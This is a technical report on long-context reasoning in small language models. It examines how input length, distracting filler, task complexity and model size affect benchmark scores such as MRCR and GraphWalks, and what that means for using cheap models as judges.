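# Long-context reasoning in small language models: model size, task complexity and weak judges

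## Model size, context length and task difficulty: the terms of the question

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Companies that build such models usually offer several sizes, with the smaller ones faster and cheaper to run. Long-context reasoning means using a model on a very long input, sometimes as long as several books, when the answer depends on material scattered through it. Small models generally do worse at this than large ones. This report examines how much of that shortfall comes from size itself, and how much from training or from how people arrange the work. Whether a weak model can judge the long outputs of a stronger one depends on the answer.

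Discussions of these comparisons often conflate four variables: input length, the amount of distracting text in the input, task complexity and model size.

### Size and strength

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Developers who release their models openly tend to put the count in the name, so Yi-6B and Yi-34B have about 6 billion and 34 billion parameters. Commercial developers mostly don't disclose it. When OpenAI announced GPT‑5.4 mini and nano, it gave prices ($0.75 and $0.20 per million input tokens) but no parameter counts, so outsiders know only the order of sizes within the family.

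In this report, a weak model is one that has lower accuracy on the task in question than a strong model, whatever their sizes. Strength depends on training as well as size, so comparing a small model with a large one isolates the effect of size only if their training matches. In *RULER*, an early set of long-input tests, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) came close to this by comparing three Yi models, with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters, that were trained on the same blend of data and up to the same input length.

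### How a model takes in a long text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) puts a token at roughly four characters of English, or about three quarters of a word, though the ratio varies because each developer splits text differently. Roberts and colleagues warn in *Needle Threading* (2024) against comparing token counts across models, since equal counts can represent quite different amounts of text.

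The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can accept at once. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists its growth from 512 tokens in 2017 to two million in early 2026. One million tokens, or about 700,000 English words, is now common among leading models, and the startup Mirendil (2026) reports ten million for its model Fern. Products differ in how they handle text that exceeds the limit. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, when sent 1,105,498 tokens, returned an error message giving the maximum as 1,048,576. Some chat interfaces instead drop the earlier part of the text, and the user may not notice.

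For the token at each position, the model computes a list of numbers that represents the token in context, drawing on the positions before it. It does this through attention, which weights each earlier position by its relevance to the current one and mixes in information in proportion to those weights. Information from later positions cannot reach earlier ones. As Zou and Tang (2026) explain in *Trace as State*, this means that if the question comes at the end of a long document, the model has built its representation of every page without the question. The question can still affect what the model draws from those pages afterwards, but it cannot change how the model encoded them.

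Text that the model writes is added to the same row. A model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, can therefore use them when it produces its answer. On a search problem, the chain of thought might list the places already searched and those still to visit. Zou and Tang treat it as a written record of progress that may be incomplete or wrong. Many current models produce a long chain of thought by default, and developers market them as reasoning models.

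### Advertised and effective length

An advertised context window describes only how many tokens a model accepts, and sometimes it overstates that number. OpenAI documents a window of 400,000 tokens for GPT‑5.4 mini, but *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that the service consistently rejected inputs of about 300,000 tokens as too long, so the study settled on 220,000.

A model can accept a long input and still perform poorly on it, so its performance has to be measured. The effective context length is the input length up to which a model's accuracy on a stated task stays above a stated threshold. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on 13 tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples per task at each length. They set the threshold at 85.6 percent, the score of an older model, Llama2-7B, at 4,000 tokens. Every model tested had a claimed context window of at least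 32,000 tokens, but only about half of them exceeded the threshold at that length.

The threshold and the choice of tasks are both conventions. Roberts and colleagues calculated a separate effective length for each of their tasks, and the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro ranged from zero to 17 percent of the advertised limit. An effective length therefore means very little unless the task and threshold are also given.

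### Finding one item and combining many

The needle in a haystack is the oldest of the common long-input tests. The tester hides one sentence in a long stretch of unrelated text and asks the model for the information in it. In Hsieh and colleagues' version, the sentence gives "the special magic number" for some word, and the surrounding text consists of essays. This tests retrieval, the ability to find an item stated in the input. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Brazilian model, replaces the test with a harder one because most models now score above 98 percent.

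Retrieval gets harder when the haystack contains distractors, text that resembles the evidence but is irrelevant to the answer. If the essays give one magic number for "long-context" and another for "large-model", the model has to match the right word as well as find a number. In the extreme version, the whole haystack consists of sentences like these.

In other tasks, the answer is not in any single place in the text. Hsieh and colleagues scatter statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through a long text and ask for every variable that holds 12345. To include X3, the model must connect X2 to X1. Another of their tasks asks for the most frequent words in a long list, so the answer depends on the whole list. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses simulated business documents to test extracting facts from one document separately from combining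 facts from several. Every model tested was less accurate at combining facts than at extracting them.

In this report, task complexity means the number of steps a solution needs and how much each step depends on earlier ones. It can vary while context length stays fixed. For example, 100,000 tokens of filler can contain a chain of two variables or a chain of ten.

### MRCR: the third poem about tapirs

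Two tests recur in the evidence on long inputs. OpenAI released its versions of both in April 2025 and described how they work in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. One of them, MRCR (multi-round coreference), goes back to earlier work at Google. Its input is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. Two, four or eight of the requests are identical, and at the end the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them.

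In a toy example, a user makes six requests: a poem about tapirs, a blog post about rocks, a short story about tapirs, another poem about tapirs, a poem about frogs, and one more poem about tapirs. The model answers each in turn. The user then asks it to return the second poem about tapirs, with a given string of random characters in front. The correct output is that string followed by the fourth reply, word for word.

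To reproduce the second tapir poem, the model has to pass over the frog poem and the tapir story, which each differ from the target in one respect. It must also keep count, because the three tapir poems were requested in the same words. Mai and Attia explain the scoring in *HELM Long Context*, a leaderboard run at Stanford. An output without the random string in front gets zero. Otherwise a standard program measures how closely the output matches the correct reply, from 0 to 1, so a slightly garbled copy still scores close to 1. Some evaluators count only exact copies, which makes their scores lower and not comparable with the others.

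### GraphWalks: following arrows

GraphWalks fills the input with a list of the edges in a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The nodes have meaningless hexadecimal names, so general knowledge doesn't help. The model must return either all nodes at a given distance from a starting node or all parents of a given node, meaning the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

Suppose the list reads: d4→b9, a3→7f, c1→e8, 7f→c1, a3→d4, d4→c1. The task is to find the nodes exactly two steps from a3. Arrows lead from a3 to 7f and d4. The arrow from 7f leads to c1, and the arrows from d4 lead to b9 and c1, so the answer is b9 and c1. Finding every node one step away before going on to two steps is called breadth-first search, and published results often label the task BFS.

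The order of the list forces a reader to go back. The first edge, d4→b9, supplies half the answer, but the reader doesn't learn that d4 matters until the fifth edge. OpenAI says that a single read-through could in principle solve an MRCR problem, whereas GraphWalks requires moving back and forth. That description of GraphWalks fits the search task better than the parents task. The parents of c1 are 7f and d4, and a reader who knows the question in advance can find them by checking each edge once, independently of the others.

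Evaluators score GraphWalks either by exact match or by F1, which balances two fractions: the share of returned nodes that are right and the share of right nodes that the model returned. A model that answers only c1 in the search above has fractions of 1 and ½, which gives

F1 = 2 × (1 × ½) / (1 + ½) = ⅔,

and an exact-match score of zero. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, a benchmark that follows models from 8,000 to one million tokens, file MRCR under retrieval and GraphWalks under reasoning. Neither test varies length alone. A longer MRCR conversation contains more near-miss requests and a longer GraphWalks input more irrelevant edges, so the noise grows with the length.

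### A lower level or a steeper decline

"Small models do worse on long inputs" can mean that a small model is worse than a large one at every length, or that it loses more than a large one does as the input grows. Only the second would be a penalty specific to length. The scores below are invented to show the difference.

| Model | Score at 8K tokens | Score at 32K | Score at 128K | Points lost | Effective length, threshold 75 | Effective length, threshold 55 |
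|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90 | 85 | 80 | 10 | at least 128K | at least 128K |
| Small A | 70 | 65 | 60 | 10 | below 8K | at least 128K |
| Small B | 85 | 70 | 50 | 35 | 8K | 32K |

Small A trails Large by 20 points at every input length, so whatever holds it back is already present at 8,000 tokens. Small B trails by only 5 points on short inputs, but the gap grows to 15 and then 30 points as inputs get longer. The small model's extra loss is the number of points it loses between short and long inputs minus the number the large model loses. This is 10 − 10 = 0 for Small A and 35 − 10 = 25 for Small B.

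Someone who tested only at 128,000 tokens would see two small models scoring below a large one and could not tell the cases apart. Effective length does not help much either, because the ranking depends on the threshold. Small B looks better on long inputs if the threshold is 75, but Small A does if it is 55. Hsieh and colleagues found a real example in two seven-billion-parameter models. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, LWM lost 13 points and Mistral-v0.2 lost 18, but Mistral still scored higher at 32,000, and LWM was below their threshold from the start.

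Which model "loses more" also depends on the scale. Large and Small A both lose 10 points. As a share of the starting score, Small A loses slightly more (14 percent against 11). Measured by errors, Large does worse, since its errors double from 10 to 20 while Small A's grow by a third. Huang and colleagues use the share, which is defensible if added length makes every model lose the same fraction of the answers it would otherwise get right. On that assumption, Small A should have ended at about 62, so its score of 60 shows a small extra loss. Small B declines more steeply than Large on all three scales, which makes that finding more trustworthy than one that appears on a single scale.

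Very low scores are misleading for a different reason. A model that scores 10 percent on short inputs can lose only 10 points on longer ones, so it will look stable. Hsieh and colleagues chose tasks that most models handle decently at 4,000 tokens, which leaves room for scores to fall.

The distinction matters because cheap models do a good deal of reading and checking. OpenAI recommends GPT‑5.4 nano for classification, data extraction and ranking, and describes systems in which GPT‑5.4 mini reviews large files while a larger model makes the final judgment. Researchers also use models to judge whether another model's output is correct or which of two outputs is better. The choice of judge can change the score. On a test of instruction following called MultiChallenge, OpenAI found that the standard judge, GPT‑4o, often marked answers wrongly. With o3-mini as the judge, GPT‑4.1's score rose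 from 38.3 to 46.2 percent. The better judge was a reasoning model whose name marks it as small, which suggests that a small model is not always a weak judge.

Suppose a team picks a cheap judge after comparing it with an expensive one on one-page answers. If the cheap judge resembles Small A, the team can already see from that comparison how much worse it is. If it resembles Small B, the two judges look nearly equal on the short answers, and the cheap one does noticeably worse only on long answers, which the team didn't check.

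## What makes a long input hard to reason over

Besides having more tokens, a fifty-page answer usually contains more near-repetitions, separate claims to check and statements that a later passage revises than a one-page answer does. The sentence that matters is also more likely to be in the middle. Any of these differences could lower a model's accuracy. To find out which ones do, an experimenter has to change one and hold the rest constant, and few experiments do this cleanly.

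### Length with as little else as possible

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to isolate the effect of input length. They took problems that models solve fairly well on short inputs, split each into evidence and question, and put filler between the two. The four tasks were summing three out of 50 listed variables, solving school word problems (GSM8K), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and writing short programs (HumanEval). They mainly tested two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

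A model might fail such a problem only because it can no longer find the evidence. Du and colleagues tested this separately by having the model recite the evidence and the question word for word, counting any deviation as a failure. Llama recited 97 percent of the exam questions correctly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it, yet its accuracy at answering them fell from 63 to 39 percent. On the summing task, its recitation fell by 17 points and its accuracy by 85. Mistral's recitation of the exam questions dropped by 29 points at 30,000 tokens, so the "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title doesn't hold everywhere. At 15,000 tokens, though, Mistral's recitation was intact and its accuracy had already fallen by 17 points.

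The filler in these runs was essays, which might distract a model, so the experimenters replaced them with whitespace. Next they moved the whitespace to the front, so that the evidence came right before the question, as in the short version. Finally they masked the filler, which removed it from the attention calculation. The model then used exactly the same tokens as in the short version, and only their positions differed. A model uses the distance between tokens, and the masked filler still counted towards that distance.

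The table gives the points of accuracy lost with 30,000 tokens of filler. The no-filler score comes from the essay runs and varied by up to about six points between conditions.

| Model and task | Score without filler | Essays | Whitespace | Whitespace, evidence next to question | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, summing | 96 | −85 | −48 | −20 | −50 |
| Llama, word problems | 88 | −12 | −7 | −7 | −20 |
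| Llama, exam questions | 63 | −24 | −20 | −19 | −21 |
| Llama, programs | 57 | −48 | −32 | −18 | −50 |
| Mistral, summing | 68 | −66 | −28 | −17 | −34 |
| Mistral, word problems | 71 | −34 | −30 | −8 | −15 |
| Mistral, exam questions | 54 | −20 | −14 | −10 | −12 |
| Mistral, programs | 35 | −35 | −11 | −10 | −8 |

On every task, padding the input with whitespace hurt performance less than padding it with essays, and moving the evidence next to the question usually reduced the loss further. Distraction and distance therefore explain part of the loss, but 7 to 20 points remained when both were reduced.

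In one of the failures, the problem defined x1 as 100, x2 as x1 and x3 as x2 + 46. Without filler, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces in between, it wrote that x2 equals 100 and, a few lines later, that it couldn't work out x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

Commercial models held up better in the whitespace test. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every summing problem at every length, and neither lost more than 7 points on any task at 30,000 tokens. Gemini gained 6 points on the word problems. Claude, however, lost 68 points on the exam questions and scored near 15 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it stopped answering in the required form. Du and colleagues ran every experiment once, so small differences mean little. The commercial models also differ from Llama and Mistral in training as well as in size.

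They also tried having the model first copy out the evidence, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt containing only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the word problems from 36 to 67 percent. Accuracy also rose almost 6 points without any filler, so shortening the input doesn't explain the whole gain. Still, the model could both find the evidence and solve the problem, and failed mainly when it had to do both within the long input.

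### Whether the filler was harmless

These experiments isolate length only if the filler itself does no harm. Liu (2026) disputes this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Small open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters read a text containing a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and had to supply the code. Neutral filler, made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, barely reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was still at least 96 percent at 32,000 tokens. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to about 50 percent.

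Masking the text hurt performance here far more than leaving it visible, although masking was supposed to be the mildest condition. Liu attributes this to the long gaps masking creates in the positions, which don't occur in training. Whitespace also seems to do more harm than neutral text. On the exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59 percent without filler, 58 percent with neutral text that brought the input to about 4,000 tokens, and 36 percent with whitespace of the same length.

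However, the secret-code task requires only copying, and the losses in the table are on tasks that require more. Liu reproduced the masking loss on exam questions in a 7-billion-parameter model, but did not test them with visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens. Neither study tested a reasoning task with 30,000 tokens of visible, neutral text, which would settle the matter.

In *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation*, Ponnusamy, Chandran and Hossain (2026) put 15,000 words of irrelevant text in front of 200 general-knowledge questions. Errors rose from three to four for Llama-3.1-70B and from two to five for Qwen1.5-14B. But the models found these questions so easy that a moderate loss of ability would hardly show, and none of the answers depended on the added text.

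Irrelevant filler can greatly reduce small models' performance on tasks that require more than copying. We don't yet know whether this is because of the number of tokens or the strangeness of the filler.

### Distractors and contradictions

Liu also held the length fixed and replaced the neutral filler with many statements in the same form as the evidence, each giving a secret code for some noun. At 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to between 11 and 21 percent.

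This collapse in accuracy reflects contradictions in the text. The nouns came from a list of only 51, so some statements gave a second code for the river itself. Some texts of up to 2,048 tokens happened to contain no second code, and accuracy on those was 97 to 100 percent across the five models, compared with 25 to 52 percent on texts of the same lengths with at least one. Nothing in the text marked which river code was right, so a careful human reader would also have had to guess. Statements about other nouns, which are distractors in the usual sense, did very little harm at these lengths.

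Real documents make harder distractors. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a whole collection of documents and name the one that answers a query. They filled the collection mostly with documents that were close to the right one but didn't answer the query. The model picked the right document 96 percent of the time from 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens), but 0.2 percent of the time from 10,000 (about a million tokens).

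A conventional search system trained from the same base model encodes each document separately, so it never processes a long input, but its score also fell from 96 to 20 percent. Most of the decline therefore comes from having more plausible wrong documents to choose from. The remaining 20 points or so come from reading all the documents in one input.

### Evidence in the middle

The position of the evidence can affect accuracy even when its wording and the total input length stay the same. Accuracy is often highest when the evidence is near the beginning or end of the input and lowest when it is in between, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked whether this dip disappears when the model doesn't have to write anything. They tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a given list of options, alongside two ordinary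 language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. The inputs were between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens long, and for each question they located the one sentence that supports the answer.

All three models were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle, where Jev scored 80.4 percent. Restricting a model's output evidently doesn't prevent reading errors, which matters for judges that return only a verdict. On another set of tasks, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5 percent on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 percent at around 20,000. But the longer inputs came with different questions, so something other than length may have made them harder.

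*FocuSFT* (2026), a paper on training models for long inputs, traces the dip to a bias in attention. Tokens at both ends of the input receive more weight than those in the middle, regardless of relevance. Every later position can draw on the first few tokens, and attention weights must add up to one, so models learn to put weight on those tokens when nothing relevant is available. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

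The dip doesn't appear in every test. Ponnusamy and colleagues hid a single fact at the start, middle or end of texts of up to 15,000 words, and their models found it in all three places. The dip also can't explain the results in the table above, because Du and colleagues always put the evidence at the beginning or right before the question.

### The number of items

Checking a long document often means making many small judgments and combining them. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models on tasks like this, such as reading 200 film reviews and reporting how many are positive. It used only items that every model handled correctly one at a time, so no single item was difficult. Success rates fell slowly up to somewhere between 20 and 100 items, then steeply. With 2,000 items, every model got the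 total right less than 20 percent of the time.

Accuracy falls on long inputs partly because only an exactly correct total counts, so an error rate too small to notice on single items can make accuracy collapse. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of misjudging each item, independently of the others, its chance of judging all n items correctly is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90 percent for 100 items, 37 percent for 1,000 and 14 percent for 2,000.

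The actual errors were less orderly than that. When the models also had to list their answer for each item, Grok 4 Fast averaged 117 wrong items in the runs where it made such mistakes, compared with five or six for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models sometimes labelled every item correctly and still got the total wrong. They left items out in 171 of 4,620 runs and seldom warned the user, suggesting smaller batches in only 27 of those runs.

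More items also mean more tokens. To separate their effects, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to each item ("The grass is green. The sky is blue" and so on, repeated seven times), which raised the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates hardly changed for any given number of items. Across all runs, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length. With the number of items held fixed, the correlation with length was close to zero.

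This seems to contradict the finding that length alone hurts, and the two studies tested overlapping lengths. But with a hundred items, Chen and colleagues compared inputs of about 14,000 tokens without padding to inputs of 33,000 with it, whereas Du and colleagues compared long inputs with short ones. On the exam questions, Llama lost 21 points within the first 7,500 tokens of essays and only 3 more by 30,000, so an experiment that began at 14,000 tokens would have missed most of the loss. The summing task doesn't fit this explanation, because Llama's loss there grew from 60 points at 15,000 tokens to 85 at 30,000.

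The experiments also used different models and filler. The padding experiment used models such as DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which are much larger than Llama-3.1-8B, and the commercial models in the whitespace test had also lost little performance. The repeated sentences in the padding experiment resemble the neutral text that Liu found harmless. A model can also judge a film review without connecting it to a question on the other side of the filler.

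The two results are therefore compatible. When a task consists of many easy judgments, the number of judgments is a better guide to how much a model can handle at once than the number of tokens. A small model may still fail to solve one harder problem across 30,000 tokens of filler.

### A state that keeps changing

Film reviews can be read independently of one another, but in some texts each new line changes the combined result of the earlier ones. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on such texts, with inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Half of the benchmark's 12 tasks require state tracking, in which the text gives a starting situation and a long series of changes, and the model has to work out the final state. One of these tasks describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls hidden under them. The text lists a long series of cup swaps and then asks where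 the balls on one table are. Each step is trivial and only the current positions need remembering, so a patient person could get this right with pen and paper.

The other six tasks involve learning patterns, such as predicting a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games. A longer input should help with these tasks because it contains more examples.

As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, models lost up to 80 percent of their initial score. Some of the open models ran out of context window at 128,000 tokens once their chain of thought was added, which by itself pushes scores towards zero. The five commercial models' average score on state tracking fell from 2.0 to 0.9 standard deviations above the mean of all models and lengths, while their average on pattern learning fell only from 1.2 to 1.0. For most models, retrieval scores were much more stable over the same range.

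At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models often did no better than simple guessing rules on the cups task and similar tasks. Yen and colleagues had told the models not to rely on code, which would have made these tasks easy.

Longer inputs in this benchmark contain more swaps, so the decline reflects both length and the number of steps. A variant of another task, which describes piles of coins, separates the two effects better. In the standard version of that task, 90 percent of the changes add or remove a coin and 10 percent swap two piles. A reader can tally additions and removals in any order, but swaps make the order matter, because after piles 2 and 4 trade places, every later change to pile 2 affects different coins.

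Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps to 90 percent while keeping the input length the same. On shorter inputs, scores fell by as much as half, so dependence between steps adds difficulty separately from length. By 128,000 tokens, scores on both the original and the 90 percent version had fallen to about 60 percent, which is worse than repeating the initial number of coins would score.

### Fragmented real-life material

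Ordinary documents mix the causes of difficulty that artificial tasks separate. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, uses group chats, personal notes, revision histories, bank statements and workout logs. One task gives the model a long chat about a book club dinner and asks for the date and place the group settled on after several changes. Each of the 405 tasks has a checklist of 13 requirements on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them.

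Ten leading models from the spring of 2026 solved 13.8 percent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3 percent. The strict scoring explains much of why these rates are low, since GPT-5.4 met at least 60 percent of the requirements on about 77 percent of the tasks.

Length doesn't predict the failures well. Fragmented notes and revisions were the hardest category, with 12.0 percent solved, although these inputs averaged only 13,000 tokens. Models solved slightly more of the tasks based on activity logs (13.1 percent), which averaged 32,500 tokens. GPT-5.4 did best on inputs above 32,000 tokens. The tasks differ across lengths, so these results don't prove that length is harmless. Several models did worse on longer inputs when they answered without a chain of thought.

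Between 76 and 84 percent of the failed answers, depending on the model, misread or wrongly combined information from the input. Between 35 and 45 percent left out something relevant, and many did both. In one case the model wrongly identified the person who had set up a chat channel as the team's senior member, and so got every working relationship in the channel wrong.

GPT-5.1 judged these answers against the checklist without seeing the original material. It had tended to follow its instructions less reliably when it was given that material too.

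### Attention dilution

A common explanation for losses on long inputs starts from a property of attention: the weights that a position assigns must add up to one. If the evidence has a relevance score s* and every other position j has a score sⱼ, the weight on the evidence is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ)).

Each additional token increases the softmax denominator and so reduces the attention weight on the evidence. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls this dilution, since a fixed total of attention is shared among more positions, and distinguishes it from the increase in computation.

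The effect of dilution depends on the scores. Suppose the evidence scores 10 and every filler token scores 0. The evidence then contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and each filler token contributes 1. With 1,000 filler tokens, the evidence keeps 96 percent of the weight, and with 30,000 it keeps 42 percent. If the filler is replaced by four near-copies of the evidence that score 9, each contributes about 8,100, and the evidence keeps 40 percent, slightly less than with 30,000 filler tokens.

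Liu measured this weight in more than 126,000 trials. Its logarithm accounted for 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the models' losses, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length accounted for 2 to 8 percent. This is a correlation, since Liu didn't alter the attention to test its effect. The correlation also depends heavily on the texts with contradictory codes. In texts without them, where losses were small, the weight accounted for only 2 to 10 percent of the variation.

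Gollapudi and colleagues found that in one layer of their document-search model, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. To counter this, they let some layers attend to only a selection of the documents and multiplied the relevance scores by log N, where N is the number of documents. This multiplication changes the softmax term for a document with score s from e^s to N^s. Documents with a score of 0 then add about N in total to the denominator, while a document with a score above 1 contributes more than N, so its share no longer shrinks as the collection grows.

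With these changes, accuracy at a million tokens rose from 0.2 to 20.0 percent, close to the conventional search system's 20.2 percent. This is the best evidence that dilution causes failures, because reducing dilution restored accuracy. The evidence comes from one very small model, trained on collections of 256 documents and tested on collections of up to 10,000.

Attention dilution doesn't explain every loss. Masked filler receives no attention weight, so it can't dilute attention, yet Llama and Mistral still lost between 8 and 50 points with 30,000 masked tokens. Unfamiliar positions are a more likely cause of those losses. Dilution also doesn't explain why swapping piles is harder to follow than adding coins at the same input length, or why a model that has labelled every review correctly would report the wrong total.

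## Whether smaller models lose more as the input grows

On long inputs, small models usually score lower than larger ones from the same developer, but it is less clear that their scores fall faster as the input grows. In published comparisons, some small models lose more than the larger ones and some lose less. In several cases, which model loses more depends on the scale used to measure the loss.

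### The GPT-5.4 family

When OpenAI announced GPT‑5.4 mini and nano in March 2026, it published their scores next to those of the full GPT‑5.4 and the older GPT‑5 mini. The scores below are percentages, with each model at its highest reasoning setting. GPQA Diamond consists of short, difficult science questions, so it gives an idea of each model's ability on short inputs. The MRCR conversations contain eight identical requests.

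| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.0 | 88.0 | 82.8 | 81.6 |
| MRCR, 64K–128K tokens | 86.0 | 47.7 | 44.2 | 35.1 |
| MRCR, 128K–256K tokens | 79.3 | 33.6 | 33.1 | 19.4 |
| GraphWalks search, up to 128K | 93.1 | 76.3 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| GraphWalks parents, up to 128K | 89.8 | 71.5 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

The small models are much further behind GPT‑5.4 on long inputs than on the science questions. On the science questions, mini scores 5 points below GPT‑5.4 and nano 10 points below. On the shorter MRCR conversations, the gaps are 38 and 42 points, and on GraphWalks they range from 17 to 39.

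This doesn't prove that length widens the gap. The science questions and the MRCR conversations differ in task as well as length, and the table has no MRCR scores for short conversations. If mini scored only 50 percent on an 8,000-token conversation with eight identical requests, its main difficulty would be telling the requests apart. The GraphWalks rows don't isolate the effect of length either, because each one averages over all lengths up to 128,000 tokens.

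GPT‑5 mini almost matches GPT‑5.4 nano on the science questions. But it scores 9 points lower on the shorter MRCR conversations, 14 points lower on the longer ones, and 13 points higher on the parents task. So two cheap models that score similarly on short questions can differ a lot on long inputs, with each ahead on some tasks.

### Points, shares, errors and odds

Only the MRCR rows give scores for the same task at two lengths. From the shorter conversations to the longer ones, GPT‑5.4 loses 6.7 points, mini 14.1 and nano 11.1. Mini loses 7.4 points more than GPT‑5.4 and nano loses 4.4 more, and this extra loss looks specific to length.

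However, a model that starts at 86 percent is in a different position from one that starts at 48. Statisticians often compare such scores in log-odds. The odds are the number of successes per failure, so a score of 86 percent corresponds to odds of 0.86/0.14, or about 6.1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds,

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the score as a fraction. They are zero at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below it. Halving the odds always subtracts 0.69 from the log-odds, but it takes a score of 50 percent down to 33 and a score of 98 percent only down to 96.

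This scale fits a simple hypothesis, that a longer input makes every question harder by the same amount for every model. In a common statistical model of test results, all models would then lose the same amount of log-odds, and those with scores near 50 percent would lose the most points. For GPT‑5.4, the loss is

ln(0.860 / 0.140) − ln(0.793 / 0.207) = 1.815 − 1.343 = 0.472.

The table compares this with the other models and with three simpler measures.

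| Model | Points lost | Share of score lost | Growth in errors | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7 | 8% | 48% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.1 | 30% | 27% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 11.1 | 25% | 20% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.7 | 45% | 24% | 0.81 |

Nano declines as much as GPT‑5.4 in log-odds, and mini declines only slightly more. GPT‑5.4 declines the most by growth in errors. GPT‑5 mini has the largest loss on the other three measures, but it belongs to an older generation, so its training may be the reason.

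Points are the more useful measure for a company deciding whether to give longer files to a cheap model, because they show how much more will go wrong. By that measure, small models do lose more as the input grows. Log-odds are better for judging whether small models have a particular weakness with long inputs, and on that measure there is little evidence of one within the GPT‑5.4 family.

Even the log-odds are only a rough guide here, because an MRCR score measures similarity to the correct reply, not the probability of success. A model that copies half of the replies perfectly and garbles the rest beyond recognition gets the same score as one that always gets half of the text right. A wrong poem about tapirs also shares some text with the right one, so the lowest realistic score is above zero. OpenAI gives no margins of error, and the difference between 0.47 and 0.59 may be due to chance.

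### The GPT-5.6 family and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced three models in July, Sol, Terra and Luna, priced at $5, $2.50 and $1 per million input tokens. The announcement calls them three sizes but gives no parameter counts. The table also includes GPT‑5.5, the leading model of the previous generation.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
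| MRCR, 256K–512K tokens | 91.5 | 89.6 | 41.3 | 81.5 |
| MRCR, 512K–1M tokens | 73.8 | 72.5 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| GraphWalks search, 256K | 90.7 | 76.9 | 81.3 | 73.7 |
| GraphWalks search, 1M | 77.1 | 71.2 | 51.2 | 45.4 |

As the input grows, Luna, the cheapest model, loses fewer points than Sol on MRCR but more on GraphWalks. On MRCR, Luna's score is the only one that doesn't fall between the shorter and longer conversations. Sol's falls by 18 points, which narrows its lead over Luna from 50 points to 32. On GraphWalks, Luna loses 30 points and Sol 14.

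On GraphWalks, Luna declines faster than Terra whether the scores are compared in points, shares, errors or log-odds, because the two models change order. Luna is 4 points ahead at 256,000 tokens and 20 points behind at a million. But the rate of decline doesn't follow the order of price within the family, since Terra, the middle model, declines more slowly than Sol. GPT‑5.5 was the flagship of its generation, yet it loses 28 points, almost as many as Luna, and declines faster than Sol, the newer flagship.

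Luna's two identical MRCR scores are strange. Luna may reliably handle some kinds of request, such as those for the first or last of the eight copies, and fail at the others whatever the length. The match could also be a coincidence or an error in the table. The scores can't be the lowest the test allows, since GPT‑5.4 mini scored 33.6 on shorter conversations. Luna does use some long inputs, because it scores 81.3 percent on GraphWalks at 256,000 tokens, and a model that ignored the list of edges couldn't guess the meaningless names of the right nodes. LayerLens' *GPT-5.6 Benchmark Review*, which repeats the MRCR figures, therefore goes too far in concluding that Luna accepts long inputs without using them.

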